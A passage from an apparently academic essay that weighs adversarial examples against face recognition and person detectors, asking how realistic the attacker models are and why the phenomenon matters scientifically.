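Supporters of adversarial clothing can reasonably object that a simpler method does not always exist, because covering the face may be illegal or draw attention, as it did for the man whom police stopped in Romford. Their objection fits the case that Gilmer and colleagues call a non-suspicious input, in which the attacker can show the camera anything that a person would accept as real. A natural-looking pattern might meet that condition, but a scarf over the face does not.

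So far, the available patterns are poorly suited to this opening. The patterned shirts leave the face bare, and forehead patches and face paint are easy to see. A computed pattern would have a clear advantage over a scarf if it defeated face recognition reliably and looked like ordinary make-up or glasses. The laboratory results have not shown a pattern that does both on a deployed system.

The reply is stronger when an attacker wants to avoid having their body detected. No ordinary item of clothing reliably hides a person from a detector, so the attacker has fewer simple alternatives. A burglar can still look for a side of the building without a camera, though, which takes only time.

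### Adversarial examples as a scientific problem

Researchers can also defend this work without claiming that anyone is about to use it in an attack. If a pair of glasses makes a network confuse two people who look nothing alike, the network compares faces differently from the way people do. Raff and colleagues have doubts about the practical risk, but they say such results raise a basic scientific question about what these models learn and why, which would deserve an answer even if no real attack ever took place.

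Part of their explanation is that models learn correlations that are useful for ordinary pictures but have no deeper connection with the objects shown. The toaster sticker by Brown and colleagues fits this account, since it presumably concentrated features that usually go with toasters. Robust models rely on fewer of these correlations, which is one reason they tend to be less accurate.

Gilmer and colleagues see adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people use it as a target. A high similarity score is a good sign that two faces belong to the same person when nobody is trying to change the score, but not when a program searches for whatever raises it. The researchers add that hand-written software and human observers can also be fooled. Learned models deserve particular study because they can fail in ways that tests on ordinary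 pictures don't reveal.

The unrealistic conditions of many experiments, such as full access to a model and steady light, make it easier to find out why an attack works. A physicist may begin with a frictionless surface for the same reason.

The same conditions become a weakness when a paper gives security as its reason. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to state their purpose and, if it is security, to describe at least one plausible attacker. Robustness is usually measured as the share of altered test pictures that a model still classifies correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* points out that it remains unclear what that share means for a vision model in use. A company deciding whether to replace its door terminals needs to know how often an intruder would get in, how many attempts they would have and what else they could try.

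Researchers can't answer those questions without access to products. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies offer rewards for reported weaknesses and publish outlines of how their systems fit together, so that laboratories can build realistic copies. Grosse and colleagues ask for more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, or that rely on transfer and get no response from the target. Experiments under those limits would also be scientifically useful, because researchers still can't reliably predict which patterns will transfer from one model to another.
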